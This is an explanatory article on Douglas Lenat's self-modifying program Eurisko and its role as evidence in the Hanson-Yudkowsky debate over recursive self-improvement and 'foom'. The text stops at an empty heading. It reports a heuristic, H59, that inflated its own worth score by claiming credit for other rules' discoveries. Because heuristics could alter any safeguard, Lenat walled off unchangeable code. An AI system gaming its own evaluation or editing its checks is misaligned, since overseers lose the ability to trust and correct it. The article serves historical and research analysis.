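# Eurisko as evidence in debates about recursive self-improvement

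## What was Eurisko, and what is recursive self-improvement?

Eurisko (Greek for "I discover") was a computer program that searched for new concepts and new rules of thumb in fields such as mathematics, war-gaming and chip design. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat (1950–2023) conceived it in 1976 and published his main account of it in 1983, while he taught at Stanford University. Unlike most programs of its day, Eurisko could examine and change its own rules of thumb, including the ones it used for changing rules.

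Because of that ability, people still cite Eurisko in arguments about the future of artificial intelligence. Some people who study the subject think that a machine able to improve itself could far surpass human intelligence in a short time. Others expect slower growth, spread over many machines and people. Eurisko is one of the few programs that have worked on themselves, and it improved for a while and then stopped. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson drew different lessons from it.

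### From AM to Eurisko

A heuristic is a fallible rule of thumb that suggests what to try next or how promising something is. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons (1982) stress that heuristics can propose things to try as well as throw out bad options, which textbooks of the time treated as their main use. One of their examples is to take an interesting function of two arguments and study what happens when both arguments are the same. This rule turns multiplication into squaring, addition into doubling, and the relation "employed by" into the idea of being self-employed.

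Lenat's doctoral project, the Automated Mathematician (AM), started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, and used them to reach arithmetic, prime numbers and a version of Goldbach's conjecture, as Johnson (1984) recounts in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. After about 200 discoveries, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat attributed this to the fixed heuristics, because he had written them for sets and AM had moved on to numbers.

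Lenat's remedy was to let the program search for heuristics the way it had searched for mathematical concepts. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes AM's method as a cycle: gather examples of a concept, look for patterns in them, form and test hypotheses, then define new concepts and start again. For Eurisko, he added two steps. The program would occasionally turn its experience into a new heuristic and, more rarely, change the form in which it stored its knowledge.

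### The working loop

Eurisko stored its knowledge in records that Lenat called units. Each unit represented a concept and had named slots for properties such as the class the concept belonged to, the more general concepts related to it, and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1000. For instance, the unit for an energy gun in a war game started with a worth of 500. Eurisko lowered this to 100 after ships with enough armour proved immune to energy guns in simulated battles.

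Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, sets out three nested loops, each of which selects something, works on it and reviews the outcome. In order, they come to this:

1. The program chooses a topic, such as number theory or games. Each topic has its own agenda of tasks, and the program stays with one topic for minutes or, rarely, days of computing time.
2. It chooses a task from that agenda, for example to find some prime palindromes. Every task carries reasons. Because reasons go stale, the program first rates the top task again and moves it down the list if its rating has dropped below the next one's.
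3. It gathers the heuristics that might help and runs them. To keep their number small, it takes only those attached to the concept in question or to more general concepts above it. A heuristic tests whether it is relevant and then acts, perhaps by defining a new concept or proposing further tasks.
4. It records the result: the time and memory used, the units created, the heuristics that succeeded. A task that failed usually goes back on the agenda, together with new tasks whose success might make it possible.

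The fleet-design problem that made Eurisko known shows how the loop works. In Traveller, a science-fiction war game, players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, covering weapons, types of damage and the rules of battle, along with a plausible first fleet of twenty large ships. The unit for playing a fleet battle had no examples yet, so a general heuristic added the task of finding some to the agenda for games.

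Eurisko learned from examples, each a battle between two fleet designs that it simulated in 2 to 30 minutes. It then listed the differences between the winner and loser and proposed several general rules, any of which would have favoured the winning design. It checked these rules against the records of earlier battles. If more than one rule fit the records, it designed new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. It used the rules that passed these tests to narrow the next round of designs. Its changes to the fleets were random at first, but became less so as it accumulated rules.

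### Heuristics that change heuristics

Eurisko was unusual because it represented each heuristic as a unit with slots, so other heuristics could inspect, copy, alter or delete it. A metaheuristic is a heuristic that creates, changes or judges other heuristics. Eurisko needed no separate machinery for metaheuristics, since a rule such as "if something has often succeeded, try to generalise it" can work on a mathematical operation, another rule or itself.

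Lenat took years to get this to work. In his first attempts, each heuristic was two large blocks of code, an IF part and a THEN part, and small changes almost always ruined them. He gradually split the blocks among dozens of specialised slots, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Lenat reports that small changes then produced a high percentage of useful rules.

The best-known example builds on a heuristic in AM that recommended looking at extreme cases, which had led AM to the prime numbers, as numbers with only two divisors. During the fleet-design runs, Eurisko arrived at a different rule, which was to choose a nearly extreme value for almost every feature of a ship or fleet. Its winning fleet had 96 of the 100 ships allowed and an agility slightly above the minimum. Yudkowsky later described this as a move from "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases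 close to extremes", which suggests that the program edited the first rule into the second. Lenat's own papers describe a less direct route, in which Eurisko generalised from many simulated battles. In both accounts, the result is a heuristic that no person had written.

The papers offer clearer cases of a metaheuristic editing a rule. One heuristic that Lenat and colleagues describe was, roughly, to look for more specialised versions of anything that is sometimes useful but sometimes just wastes time. The heuristic itself fitted this description, so Eurisko applied it to itself. One result was a useful new rule, which was to look for extremely specialised versions of anything that is sometimes useful but usually wastes time.

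In another case, a heuristic called H12 had a good record, so a second heuristic proposed generalising it, and a third did so by replacing an AND with an OR in H12's test of relevance. The new version passed the test far more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in the IF slot of a heuristic. It gave each rule only some chance of being followed while it tracked the results, and it permanently kept the AND/OR rule and a variant of one other. The program had learned something about editing heuristics, which is two steps removed from knowledge about fleets or theorems.

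Lenat also stored the control loop as units so that Eurisko could, in principle, rewrite it, but he concedes that the program's attempts always led to bugs.

### What it achieved

Lenat lists eight fields in which he tried the program: fleet design, elementary set theory and number theory, programming in Lisp, simulated biological evolution, games in general, the design of three-dimensional microchips, the discovery of heuristics, and the discovery of new kinds of slot. In the Lisp work, Eurisko found that one equality test, EQ, was a special case of a slower one, EQUAL, and tried substituting each for the other in its own functions. Most of the substitutions were useless or introduced errors, but a few were improvements.

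People took Eurisko seriously because of two results. In July 1981 its fleet of small, heavily armoured ships won the national Traveller tournament in San Mateo, California, against opponents most of whom fielded about twenty large ships with huge guns. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. Lenat had weeded out bad heuristics and rewarded good ones each morning, and he divided the credit for the win about 60/40 between himself and the program. In chip design, a heuristic that favoured symmetry led the program to a compact three-dimensional device that performs two logical operations at once. James Gibbons, an electronics specialist at Stanford, built working examples in April 1982.

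The chip design shows that the program's output could hold up in a laboratory. The tournament wins are harder to weigh, because Lenat himself wrote that the program had found loopholes in the rules of the game and that little of what it found would apply to real ships. The program also had a hundred pages of exact rules, a simulator to settle every question and a human editor.

### Self-improvement that feeds on itself

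Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself in ways that make it better at finding further improvements. A chess program that learns stronger openings does not meet this definition, because it learns no faster than before. Eurisko worked at three levels: designs, heuristics for finding designs, and heuristics for finding heuristics. A better heuristic may improve the search itself, which a better fleet design does not. The rule about near-extremes is a modest example, because Eurisko reused what it had learned in 1981 to arrive quickly at a key ship of its 1982 fleet.

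The definition does not specify how far the process will go. If each improvement enables more than one further improvement of the same size, progress can speed up. If each enables less than one, the gains shrink and the system reaches a plateau, where it stops finding useful changes.

The idea of runaway self-improvement is older than Eurisko. In his 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind (quoted in *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, organism.earth). An intelligence explosion is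 runaway growth in machine intelligence, driven by machines that design better machines. Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses people in every intellectual activity, and Eurisko never came close to that.

"Foom", a later and narrower term, means an intelligence explosion that is both very fast and local, so that one AI or project pulls ahead of the rest of the world. "Hard takeoff" means the same thing. Someone can accept that machines will one day design better machines and still reject foom, for instance because they expect improvements to leak to rival projects or think progress requires many small contributions.

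### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 about foom, the idea that a small team or a single machine could improve itself so fast that it overtook everyone else. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that this could happen. Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that an AI able to redesign itself might do it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) consists mostly of their posts and also covers a second round, held in person in 2011.

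Both men looked for precedents because there was no self-improving AI of the feared kind to study. Hanson began in November with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to build better tools until it can take over most industries. He then turned to a real team, led by the engineer Douglas Engelbart, which in the 1960s built computer tools partly in order to build better ones. The team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

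One objection to Engelbart's case is that his tools could not improve themselves, so people had to improve them. Eurisko is harder to dismiss. Although it still had a human editor, and Lenat soon left it for Cyc, a project to give computers common-sense knowledge, much of its improvement cycle ran inside the machine overnight, unattended. Eurisko could rewrite its own rules for rewriting rules in the early 1980s, but this did not lead to runaway self-improvement.

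## Where did Eurisko's progress stop, and how well is this documented?

Yudkowsky later attributed Eurisko's plateau to a lack of insight, while Lenat and Hanson blamed a lack of knowledge. Both explanations apply only if the program as a whole stopped improving, but neither Lenat, in his main paper (1983), nor Johnson, in his 1984 report, wrote that it had. When Lenat finished revising his paper in October 1982, he was looking forward to the next summer's Traveller tournament and planned to concentrate on chip design. He wrote that his attempts to make a program find new heuristics had met with "more and more success".

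A paper from the middle of a project cannot show how the project ended, but Lenat did report several smaller stops. Eurisko ran out of things to try in Traveller, found no powerful rules specific to mathematics, and introduced bugs whenever it edited its own control loop. The claim that Eurisko plateaued overall is inferred from these stops and from Lenat's move to Cyc. The inference is reasonable, but it gives little information about how suddenly progress ended or how far the program had got by then.

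The only measured decline in this history is the fall in the share of AM's concepts that were good. Neither Lenat nor Johnson gives comparable figures for Eurisko, so anyone who attributes that fall to Eurisko has confused the two programs.

### What the runs produced

Lenat ran Eurisko on the Xerox 1100, a personal computer designed for the programming language Lisp. For three fields, he gives both the computing time and some account of the results.

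| Field | Computing time | Starting material | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet design | 1,300 hours by 1982 | 146 concepts and a plausible first fleet | Two winning fleets, many rules specific to the game, and the rule about near-extremes |
| Set theory and number theory | About 500 hours | About 200 concepts and 50 heuristics | 1,000 further concepts, of which 200 were interesting; these included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot |
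| Chip design | Over 10,000 hours | Basic materials and operations, later whole conduction paths | Several devices and a few design rules, with one interesting device in about 500 plausible candidates |

Johnson adds that Eurisko simulated about 10,000 battles before the first tournament. This roughly agrees with Lenat's figures, since 1,300 hours would allow at most about eight minutes per battle, within the range he gave.

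The mathematics run comes closest to a measured rate of self-improvement, with eleven valuable heuristics in 500 hours, or about one every 45 hours. But Lenat gives only the totals, so we can't tell whether the heuristics appeared at regular intervals and Eurisko was still improving when he stopped counting, or whether all eleven appeared in, say, the first hundred hours and it had reached a plateau.

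Lenat also writes that in mathematics the program spent about half its time on useful results, many of which AM had already found. It spent a quarter on what he calls awful concepts, and a quarter on attempts to create heuristics and slots. These attempts were rare but slow. Testing a heuristic took roughly ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic helped.

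The work Eurisko spent on finding heuristics matters for recursive self-improvement because a new heuristic speeds up the search overall only if it saves more work than the program spent on finding and testing it, including work on failed candidates. Lenat does not report how much work the heuristics saved, so we cannot tell from his figures whether they saved more than Eurisko spent on finding them.

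### Fields that ran out

The clearest account of Eurisko's progress stopping concerns Traveller. In one run, Eurisko split its agenda for games into one for Traveller and one for all other games. The Traveller agenda shrank as the program ran out of things to try, and some days later Eurisko merged it back into the general one.

Eurisko stopped improving in a single field with fixed rules, and it began improving again when the rules changed. Many of its best designs were illegal or useless under the 1982 rules, but Lenat found that most of its general heuristics about the game still held. Johnson reports that the organisers published the final rules only a week or so before the tournament, which would have been too little time for Eurisko in its first year. What it had learned therefore made it faster at a related task, even after it had stopped improving at the original one.

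Lenat told Johnson that the organisers of the Traveller tournaments had threatened to discontinue them if Eurisko entered and won again in 1983, so he withdrew it.

The evidence from mathematics is less clear. Eurisko's useful finds there included a rule to look for a fast algorithm for an inverse function if it is needed even once. It drew this rule from cases such as multiplication, which is quick, and its inverse, factorisation, which is slow. The rule would help in many fields, but Eurisko found no powerful heuristics specific to sets or numbers. Lenat suggests that mathematicians may have left little that was easy to find, or that he may have organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. He reports no experiment that would distinguish between these explanations.

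There were other signs that the search often repeated itself. New concepts were so often equivalent to existing ones that Lenat needed a quick way to recognise the duplicates. New functions were often constants, the identity function (which returns its input unchanged) or copies of the functions they came from. Three of the seven new kinds of slot in the mathematics run existed to deal with these cases.

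Eurisko's progress in each field was also limited by what Lenat had put into it. He notes that a program with a simulator based on Newton's physics might arrive at Newton's laws but never at Einstein's. To give Eurisko new opportunities, someone had to describe a new field by hand. Contributors to the online forum LessWrong, who later summarised the project, treat this as the program's main limitation, which is close to the explanation Lenat came to favour.

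Even a clear drop in Eurisko's output would not prove that the program had nothing left to find. Lenat observed that research topics often appear to stagnate and then revive after a lucky discovery, and he designed Eurisko to stay with a topic for that reason. A run of a few hundred hours could end during such a lull.

### Credit without useful work

Eurisko used worth scores to decide which concepts and heuristics deserved attention, but those scores could go wrong. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, quickly reached a score of 999 out of 1000. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what made the rule so valuable. They watched it closely and found that, whenever another rule produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

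This was hard to prevent, because heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard. Lenat eventually set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not change, which meant that from then on only a person could improve it.

Other faults were less damaging. Johnson mentions new heuristics that did little except trigger themselves, which trapped the program in an endless loop. Another heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic the program had created. It was among the first that Eurisko chose to delete, which ended the problem.

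Eurisko could also credit the wrong cause without any such trick. Energy guns failed in Traveller mainly because of armour, but Eurisko attributed the failure to their inability to hit anything at long range. It inferred that weapons with no effect at one range were rarely worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was good advice, even though it came from battles the guns had lost for another reason.

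False credit could cause a plateau by drawing computing time towards rules that do nothing. It could also hide a plateau, because scores would keep rising after useful discoveries had stopped. But Lenat presents H59 as a bug he found and fixed, and he does not blame false credit for the end of any run. His account shows that the problem occurred in Eurisko, but not that it held the program back.

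### Small changes that stopped making sense

Eurisko produced most of its new ideas by making small edits to old ones. This works only if a small edit to a definition tends to produce another meaningful definition. In AM, it often did, because Lisp closely matched mathematics. For example, AM defined a set of sets in a few lines of Lisp, and replacing "set" with "list" could produce the sensible concept of a list of lists.

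As AM built on its own discoveries, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same edits mostly produced nonsense. Lenat had not expected this to be the difficulty. Lenat and Brown recall in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that adding heuristics as one more field for AM to explore had seemed straightforward. Lenat concluded from the experience that a suitable representation of knowledge mattered even more than new heuristics.

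Lenat's remedy was to use specialised slots, but in experiments with Lisp, Eurisko succeeded in changing programs only when it worked on functions he had divided into slots. Only about half of its own functions had such descriptions, and the rest remained opaque blocks of code. Lenat compared a large program to a structure in unstable equilibrium, because almost any random change causes an error. Once, after working out the concept of an atom, a basic data item in Lisp, Eurisko began to overwrite part of the data attached to atoms and destroyed the environment it was running in.

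The remedy also needed constant upkeep. As Eurisko moved into new fields, old slots filled up and it needed new ones. Lenat warned that without them the program would eventually thrash, staying busy without making progress. On average it defined one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. In chip design, for instance, some devices had hundreds of parts, all listed in a single slot. Using a heuristic for splitting any slot with three times the average number of entries, Eurisko replaced that slot with separate ones for gates, wires and several types of region. It could therefore do some of the upkeep itself, but Lenat does not record whether it could have continued to do so over a much longer run.

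Kenneth Haase, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied the same difficulty by rebuilding parts of AM and Eurisko in a program called Cyrano. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes discovery as a cycle in which a program combines old concepts into new ones and then combines those in turn. Progress stops if the program's methods cannot work on its own results.

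If a program combines 100 concepts two at a time, each way of combining them gives at most 100 × 100, or 10,000, new definitions, which a computer can list. In general, the number of definitions is a polynomial in the number of starting concepts, with degree equal to the most concepts the program can combine at once. A program that cannot reuse these definitions will run out of them. If it can reuse them, the number of possible concepts grows exponentially with each cycle, and the program needs good heuristics to find the useful ones.

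Haase's main example of a broken cycle is the heuristic that led AM from sets to numbers. It replaced every item in a list with the symbol T, so all lists of the same length became identical. Three Ts could then stand for the number 3. But the heuristic could recognise only a few simple changes to lists, such as reordering or deleting their items, and a row of identical Ts had no structure for it to use. AM applied it once and never again. Haase thought heuristics of this kind contributed significantly to AM's failure.

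Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1986) suggests that Lenat's original plan for Eurisko appears to have failed. Lenat had intended metaheuristics to adapt the program's heuristics as its stock of concepts grew. In Haase's view, he ended up relying on broad heuristics that suited many fields from the start. Haase then calls such a sweeping verdict unfair, because metaheuristics can still help a program choose between promising and useless paths.

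This explanation is the most developed of those offered for the plateau, and two researchers arrived at versions of it by building programs. But the detailed case of failure comes from AM. Lenat also admitted that his explanation was circular, because he had derived his criteria for which fields suit automated discovery from the same successes and failures that he then used the criteria to explain.

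### How much of the progress was Lenat's?

The remaining possibility is that Eurisko advanced only as long as Lenat helped it. By his account, he reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of machine time, or about a hundred times over 1,300 hours. The work for the first tournament must have been intense, since Eurisko's entry for the energy gun has a creation date of 4 June 1981, one month before the contest.

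Lenat believed that Eurisko would have corrected the errors he caught in these reviews, but only after wasting "inordinate amounts of time". If so, he mostly saved the program time. But he also wrote that neither he nor the program could have won alone, which suggests that his contribution was larger.

His 60/40 division of the credit does not resolve this, because it is a personal estimate for the tournament win and he describes no calculation behind it. To measure his contribution, he would have had to run a second copy of Eurisko without the morning reviews, which he does not report doing. He also gives no similar estimate for mathematics or chip design.

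People also contributed in ways that the estimate may not cover:

- Lenat spent years developing the slots that made changes to heuristics useful.
- He worked with two other computer scientists, Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, to condense most of AM's 243 heuristics into 50 for Eurisko.
- In number theory, he tidied up concepts that Eurisko had found, for example by replacing a slow method of factorisation with a fast one.
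- Gibbons decided that the chip search had begun at too low a level of detail and moved it from the behaviour of electric charges to the layout of conducting paths.

Someone also had to recognise when a discovery was of little use. Johnson mentions a new design for a memory cell that was best built on a Möbius strip, a twisted band with only one side.

In 1987 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber pointed out that Eurisko's user served as its evaluator, deciding which changes were improvements. The morning reviews fit this description well, but Eurisko could also evaluate some things itself. In Traveller, it checked its proposed rules against the results of simulated battles. In mathematics, it picked out 200 concepts as interesting before people confirmed its choice.

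The evidence is therefore enough to say roughly who did which kind of work, but not to give percentages. Eurisko generated the unusual designs and many of the rules, and the simulator evaluated the designs. Lenat helped judge the heuristics and could overrule the program. He also did most of the work on how Eurisko stored knowledge, with some help from the program.

Lenat helped judge Eurisko's heuristics, which is the part of the process that recursive self-improvement most depends on. If his reviews kept the search productive, progress would have slowed once he turned to Cyc, even if the program could still have found more with his help. But if Eurisko had already exhausted its fields, further reviews would have made little difference. Lenat's published account is compatible with both explanations of the plateau.

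### Can anyone check the account?

Outsiders saw some of Eurisko's results. The tournament organisers watched its fleets win, and Gibbons built one of its devices, but neither could confirm how the program had arrived at these results or how much help it had received. Johnson's report adds useful details, but he took much of it from interviews with Lenat and Lenat's own writing, so it is not an independent check on how the program worked.

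Haase came closest to independently replicating Lenat's results. He spent some hours using Eurisko at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and talked to Lenat about it. The first version of his program Cyrano copied most of Eurisko's control structure and its way of representing knowledge, and it reproduced about half of what Lenat had reported for AM. This supports the claim that the basic method could make mathematical discoveries, but it does not confirm the results in fleet or chip design, which no independent team appears to have reproduced during Lenat's lifetime.

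Researchers disagreed about how well Lenat had followed up his own work. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure for the field because nobody had studied why it succeeded and why it failed. Haase praised Lenat for going back to AM's failures at all, which he thought was unusual in AI research. Both have a point, since Lenat built a second program to address the problem but published few of the controlled comparisons that would show which of his explanations was right.

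For decades, outsiders couldn't make those comparisons either, because Lenat kept Eurisko's source code to himself and later said he had no copy. That changed in November 2023, a few months after his death. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by White_Flame, the pseudonymous programmer who found the code, describes the search. Lenat's doctoral thesis listed the names of AM's files, and searching for those names led to SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. Lenat's directories there held AM, Eurisko and material for Traveller, which the archive had kept behind a password while he was alive.

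Another programmer, known as seveno4, then got Eurisko running "with almost no changes" in Medley Interlisp, a modern revival of the system Lenat wrote it for. By 2024 people could watch the program work again. A public copy of Lenat's code now comes with instructions for starting it, stopping it, and choosing how much it prints, but they include no results from a long run.

Such a run could supply a record of progress over time, which the 1983 paper lacks. An experimenter could let Eurisko run unaided in several fields, note when each new heuristic appeared, and see whether useful ones became rarer. The program's own scores would be a poor measure of usefulness, as H59 showed. A better test would be to remove a heuristic and see whether the program did worse at finding new designs or concepts.

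The same experiment could help separate the causes. If discoveries resumed as soon as someone changed the rules of Traveller, there was probably nothing left to find under the old rules. If small edits failed more and more often as definitions grew longer, that would suggest the cause was how Eurisko represented its knowledge. If a copy with a human reviewer kept improving much longer than an unattended one, Lenat's reviews were probably essential.

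A disappointing run of the recovered code would be harder to interpret than a successful one, because a missing file or a wrong setting could stop the program early. White_Flame thought that the code might be complete, but the files for Eurisko and Traveller are mixed together in Lenat's directories, and the working version may differ from the one that won the tournaments. If an unattended copy kept finding useful heuristics for thousands of hours, that would be strong evidence against the idea that Eurisko had reached its limit. Neither result would show why Lenat kept or deleted particular heuristics in 1981. That would require notes of what he did each morning, if he left any.

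## What did Yudkowsky infer from Eurisko in 2008?

The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had already used Eurisko in an argument about machine progress in 1986, in chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation*. In *EURISKO article obtained*, a 1999 message to an email list, Yudkowsky called the program the "current record holder in seed AI" and said it had held the record since 1982. According to LessWrong's *Seed AI*, he had coined the term for a general AI that improves itself by rewriting its own code. By 2008 he was arguing that such an AI could improve itself explosively, so he needed to explain why Eurisko had not.

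### A closed loop that stalled

His explanation is in two blog posts, "Recursion, Magic" of 25 November 2008 and "Recursive Self-Improvement" of 1 December, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint in their book. In the November post, Yudkowsky was completing a list of five reasons why an AI's progress might come in sudden jumps:

- In a cascade, one development opens the way to another, as farming led to trade, debt records and eventually writing.
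- In a cycle, the output of a process becomes its next input.
- An insight makes a whole range of problems cheaper to solve.
- Recursion occurs when an AI works on the problem of redesigning itself.
- "Magic" is his word for advances that nobody can foresee, as the Victorians did not foresee nanotechnology.

Eurisko was Yudkowsky's main example of recursion, but an awkward one because no jump in capability had followed. He considered it "more recursive than either humans or natural selection" because its metaheuristics could change any heuristic, including themselves. People can improve their methods of thinking, but they cannot rewrite their brain circuits. Evolution built the human brain, but human ideas do not improve how evolution works.

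Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko "ran out of steam" because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. In his view, some of its changes were as blind as mutations and the rest followed simple heuristics, and neither method searches a huge space of possible programs quickly. People can skip most of such a search because they have abstract knowledge of the space, which he called insight. Eurisko lacked insight, so the ability to change its own rules helped it little. He acknowledged that Lenat had helped by pruning the heuristics, but said that Lenat could not push the program further either.

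This last claim goes beyond the published record, since neither Lenat nor Johnson, whose report Yudkowsky's post links to, describes a failed attempt to revive the program. A commenter on the December post also doubted it, saying that as far as they knew, Eurisko had never given up and Lenat had simply got bored of babysitting it. Another commenter, who had described Eurisko as stuck, replied that they were relying on Yudkowsky's description.

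### A compiler that improves itself

Just before he turns to Eurisko, Yudkowsky discusses the simpler case of an optimising compiler, which translates programs into machine code and makes them run faster without changing what they compute. A compiler is also a program, so someone could run it on its own code. Normally this helps only once. The new compiler is faster, but it makes the same optimisations as the old one, so a second pass produces the same result.

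The exception is a compiler that has too many possible optimisations to try in the time allowed. A faster version would try more of them and find further improvements. Yudkowsky supposes that the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, so it gets 20% more done on the next pass. He also assumes, though he calls this unrealistic, that the gain in speed is proportional to the work done. The second version is then 24% faster than the original (20% × 1.2), and the third is 24.8% faster (20% × 1.24). Later versions approach a limit of 25%.

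The successive additions are 20, 4, 0.8 and 0.16 percentage points, and each is a fifth of the one before. This ratio is the reinvestment factor, k, which measures how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces. If the first gain is a and k stays constant, the total gain after n rounds is a geometric series:

a + ak + ak² + … + akⁿ⁻¹ = a(1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k)

If k is below 1, kⁿ shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue, and the total approaches a / (1 − k). For the compiler, that is 20% / (1 − 0.2), or 25%. If k is 1, every round adds another 20 percentage points, and if k is above 1, every round adds more than the last. The table uses the same first gain of 20% with other values of k.

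| k | Total gain after 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 130% | 200% |
| 0.99 | 191% | 2,000% |
| 1 | 200% | None |
| 1.1 | 319% | None |

A k below 1 therefore means improvement eventually fades out, but the total gain can still be large. At 0.99, the compiler would end up 21 times as fast as it began. The early rounds are also a poor guide to the outcome, since the totals for 0.99 and 1 are nearly the same after ten rounds.

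Yudkowsky took k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. His post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, published on 24 November 2008, describes the reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Fermi's first self-sustaining reaction had a k of 1.0006 and doubled in intensity every two minutes, but it would not have sustained itself at a k of 0.9994.

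Yudkowsky warned that the analogy was inexact. Uranium atoms all split in much the same way, but a program cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Its k is therefore at best an average over many different improvements, and may fall as the easy ones run out.

Yudkowsky gave no value of k for Eurisko, and Lenat's totals are not detailed enough to calculate one. Saying that k was below 1 therefore only restates that Eurisko reached a plateau, without explaining why.

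### Feeding progress back into itself

In the December post, Yudkowsky approaches the problem by comparing simple and compound interest. Suppose a bond pays $10 a year. If its owner spends the interest, the total received is $30 after three years, or y = m × t after t years, where m is the yearly payment. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, later payments are larger. The value of the owner's bonds, now y, grows at a rate proportional to itself, so dy/dt = m × y, where m is now the interest rate. The solution is exponential growth, y = y₀eᵐᵗ, where y₀ is the starting value.

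Yudkowsky's general version replaces y = f(t), where progress depends on how much time has passed, with dy/dt = f(y), where the speed of progress depends on the progress already made. He argued that past trends are a poor guide to a future with a feedback loop that the past did not have, though he did not think anyone could predict a real AI's progress by solving such an equation.

Yudkowsky divided the causes of human achievement into five levels to show where the new loop would be. He did not assign Eurisko's parts to these levels, so the right-hand column below is only one plausible reading.

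| Level | In people | Nearest equivalent in Eurisko |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Natural selection, which built the brain | Lenat's programming |
| Cognitive | The brain's own algorithms | The control loop and the Lisp system |
| Metaknowledge | Science and mathematics as ways of making discoveries | Metaheuristics |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | Concepts and ordinary heuristics |
| Object level | Building a bridge | Designing a fleet or a chip |

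In human history, the top level has stayed roughly constant while the lower ones have changed. Yudkowsky argued that brains improved at a constant or slightly rising rate under steady pressure from natural selection. As evidence, he noted that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Once brains were good enough, knowledge and production grew exponentially or a little faster, although brains hardly changed. An AI that could redesign its own algorithms would connect the bottom of the table to the top, because its object-level task would be to improve itself.

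Hanson asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive, since many past innovations had also made further innovation easier. Yudkowsky replied that inventing farming and rewriting one's own source code were different enough to need separate names. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* later cited a 2001 work by Yudkowsky for the term "recursive self-improvement", but used it more broadly than he did, even for cases where people still do almost all the work.

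Eurisko is a problematic example for Yudkowsky because he thought the important kind of recursion rewrites the cognitive level. Eurisko made useful changes to its heuristics and metaheuristics, but its attempts to rewrite its control loop always led to bugs. On the reading in the table, it tested a weaker kind of self-improvement than the one he was arguing about. He could answer that the line between knowledge and algorithms is blurred in an AI, and that Eurisko's heuristics performed much of its cognition. Even so, its loop was only partly closed, which weakens his claim that it was more closed than anything before it.

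### Flatline or foom

Yudkowsky then asked what happens when the bottom level feeds back into the top. He expected either very fast progress or almost none, and gave two examples of almost none. The compiler gets a single boost from working on itself and never improves again. Eurisko improves some of its metaheuristics, uses them to make a few more improvements, and then "flatlines".

Yudkowsky gave two reasons why Eurisko could improve itself only a little. It was much worse than a person at improving things, and it had a limited number of opportunities at each level, which it used up. He expected any new AI to start out in the same position. Its programmers would have to keep improving it until its own improvements were large enough to lead to others, and only then would it take off.

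Eurisko is therefore evidence only for the part of Yudkowsky's theory about weak systems. He had examples of programs that flatlined but none of a program that took off. His argument that stronger systems would take off rested on human history and on the claim that an outcome in between would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns".

The equation alone does not support that claim. Suppose f(y) is the square root of y, so that a system with four times the ability improves twice as fast. Then y = (√y₀ + t/2)², which grows roughly with the square of time. Progress keeps speeding up, but it neither explodes nor stops. This is also true for any other power of y between 0 and 1, although the exact curve differs. A power of 1 gives exponential growth, and a higher power makes y infinite after a finite time. The range of in-between cases is therefore wide, at least in this family of equations.

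None of these curves levels off if it starts above zero. To level off, the rate of improvement must fall to zero, which could happen if the system is using up a fixed stock of possible improvements. If the stock is K and the rate is proportional to what remains, then dy/dt = r(K − y), where r is a constant, and y levels off at K. A weak start makes growth slow in all these equations, but it prevents growth only if systems below some level of ability find no improvements at all.

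Yudkowsky could reply that he meant progress as people would experience it. Even smooth progress could take a million years or an afternoon, and he saw no reason why an AI's progress should match the pace of human affairs. This is a better argument than the one from the equation, but it depends on his reading of history, which he partly withdrew in a postscript. He still thought that production grew exponentially, but was no longer sure that knowledge did.

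One reader objected that the argument worked only if nothing slowed the process. Yudkowsky asked for an example of a brake other than diminishing returns, which he thought history had nearly ruled out. He also asked why an AI would not remove such a brake. The reader replied that diminishing returns were powerful, and that a claim that foom was almost inevitable needed equations with specific numbers. Yudkowsky had not supplied any. Eurisko could not settle the disagreement, since its returns had apparently diminished.

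### How strong does the loop have to be?

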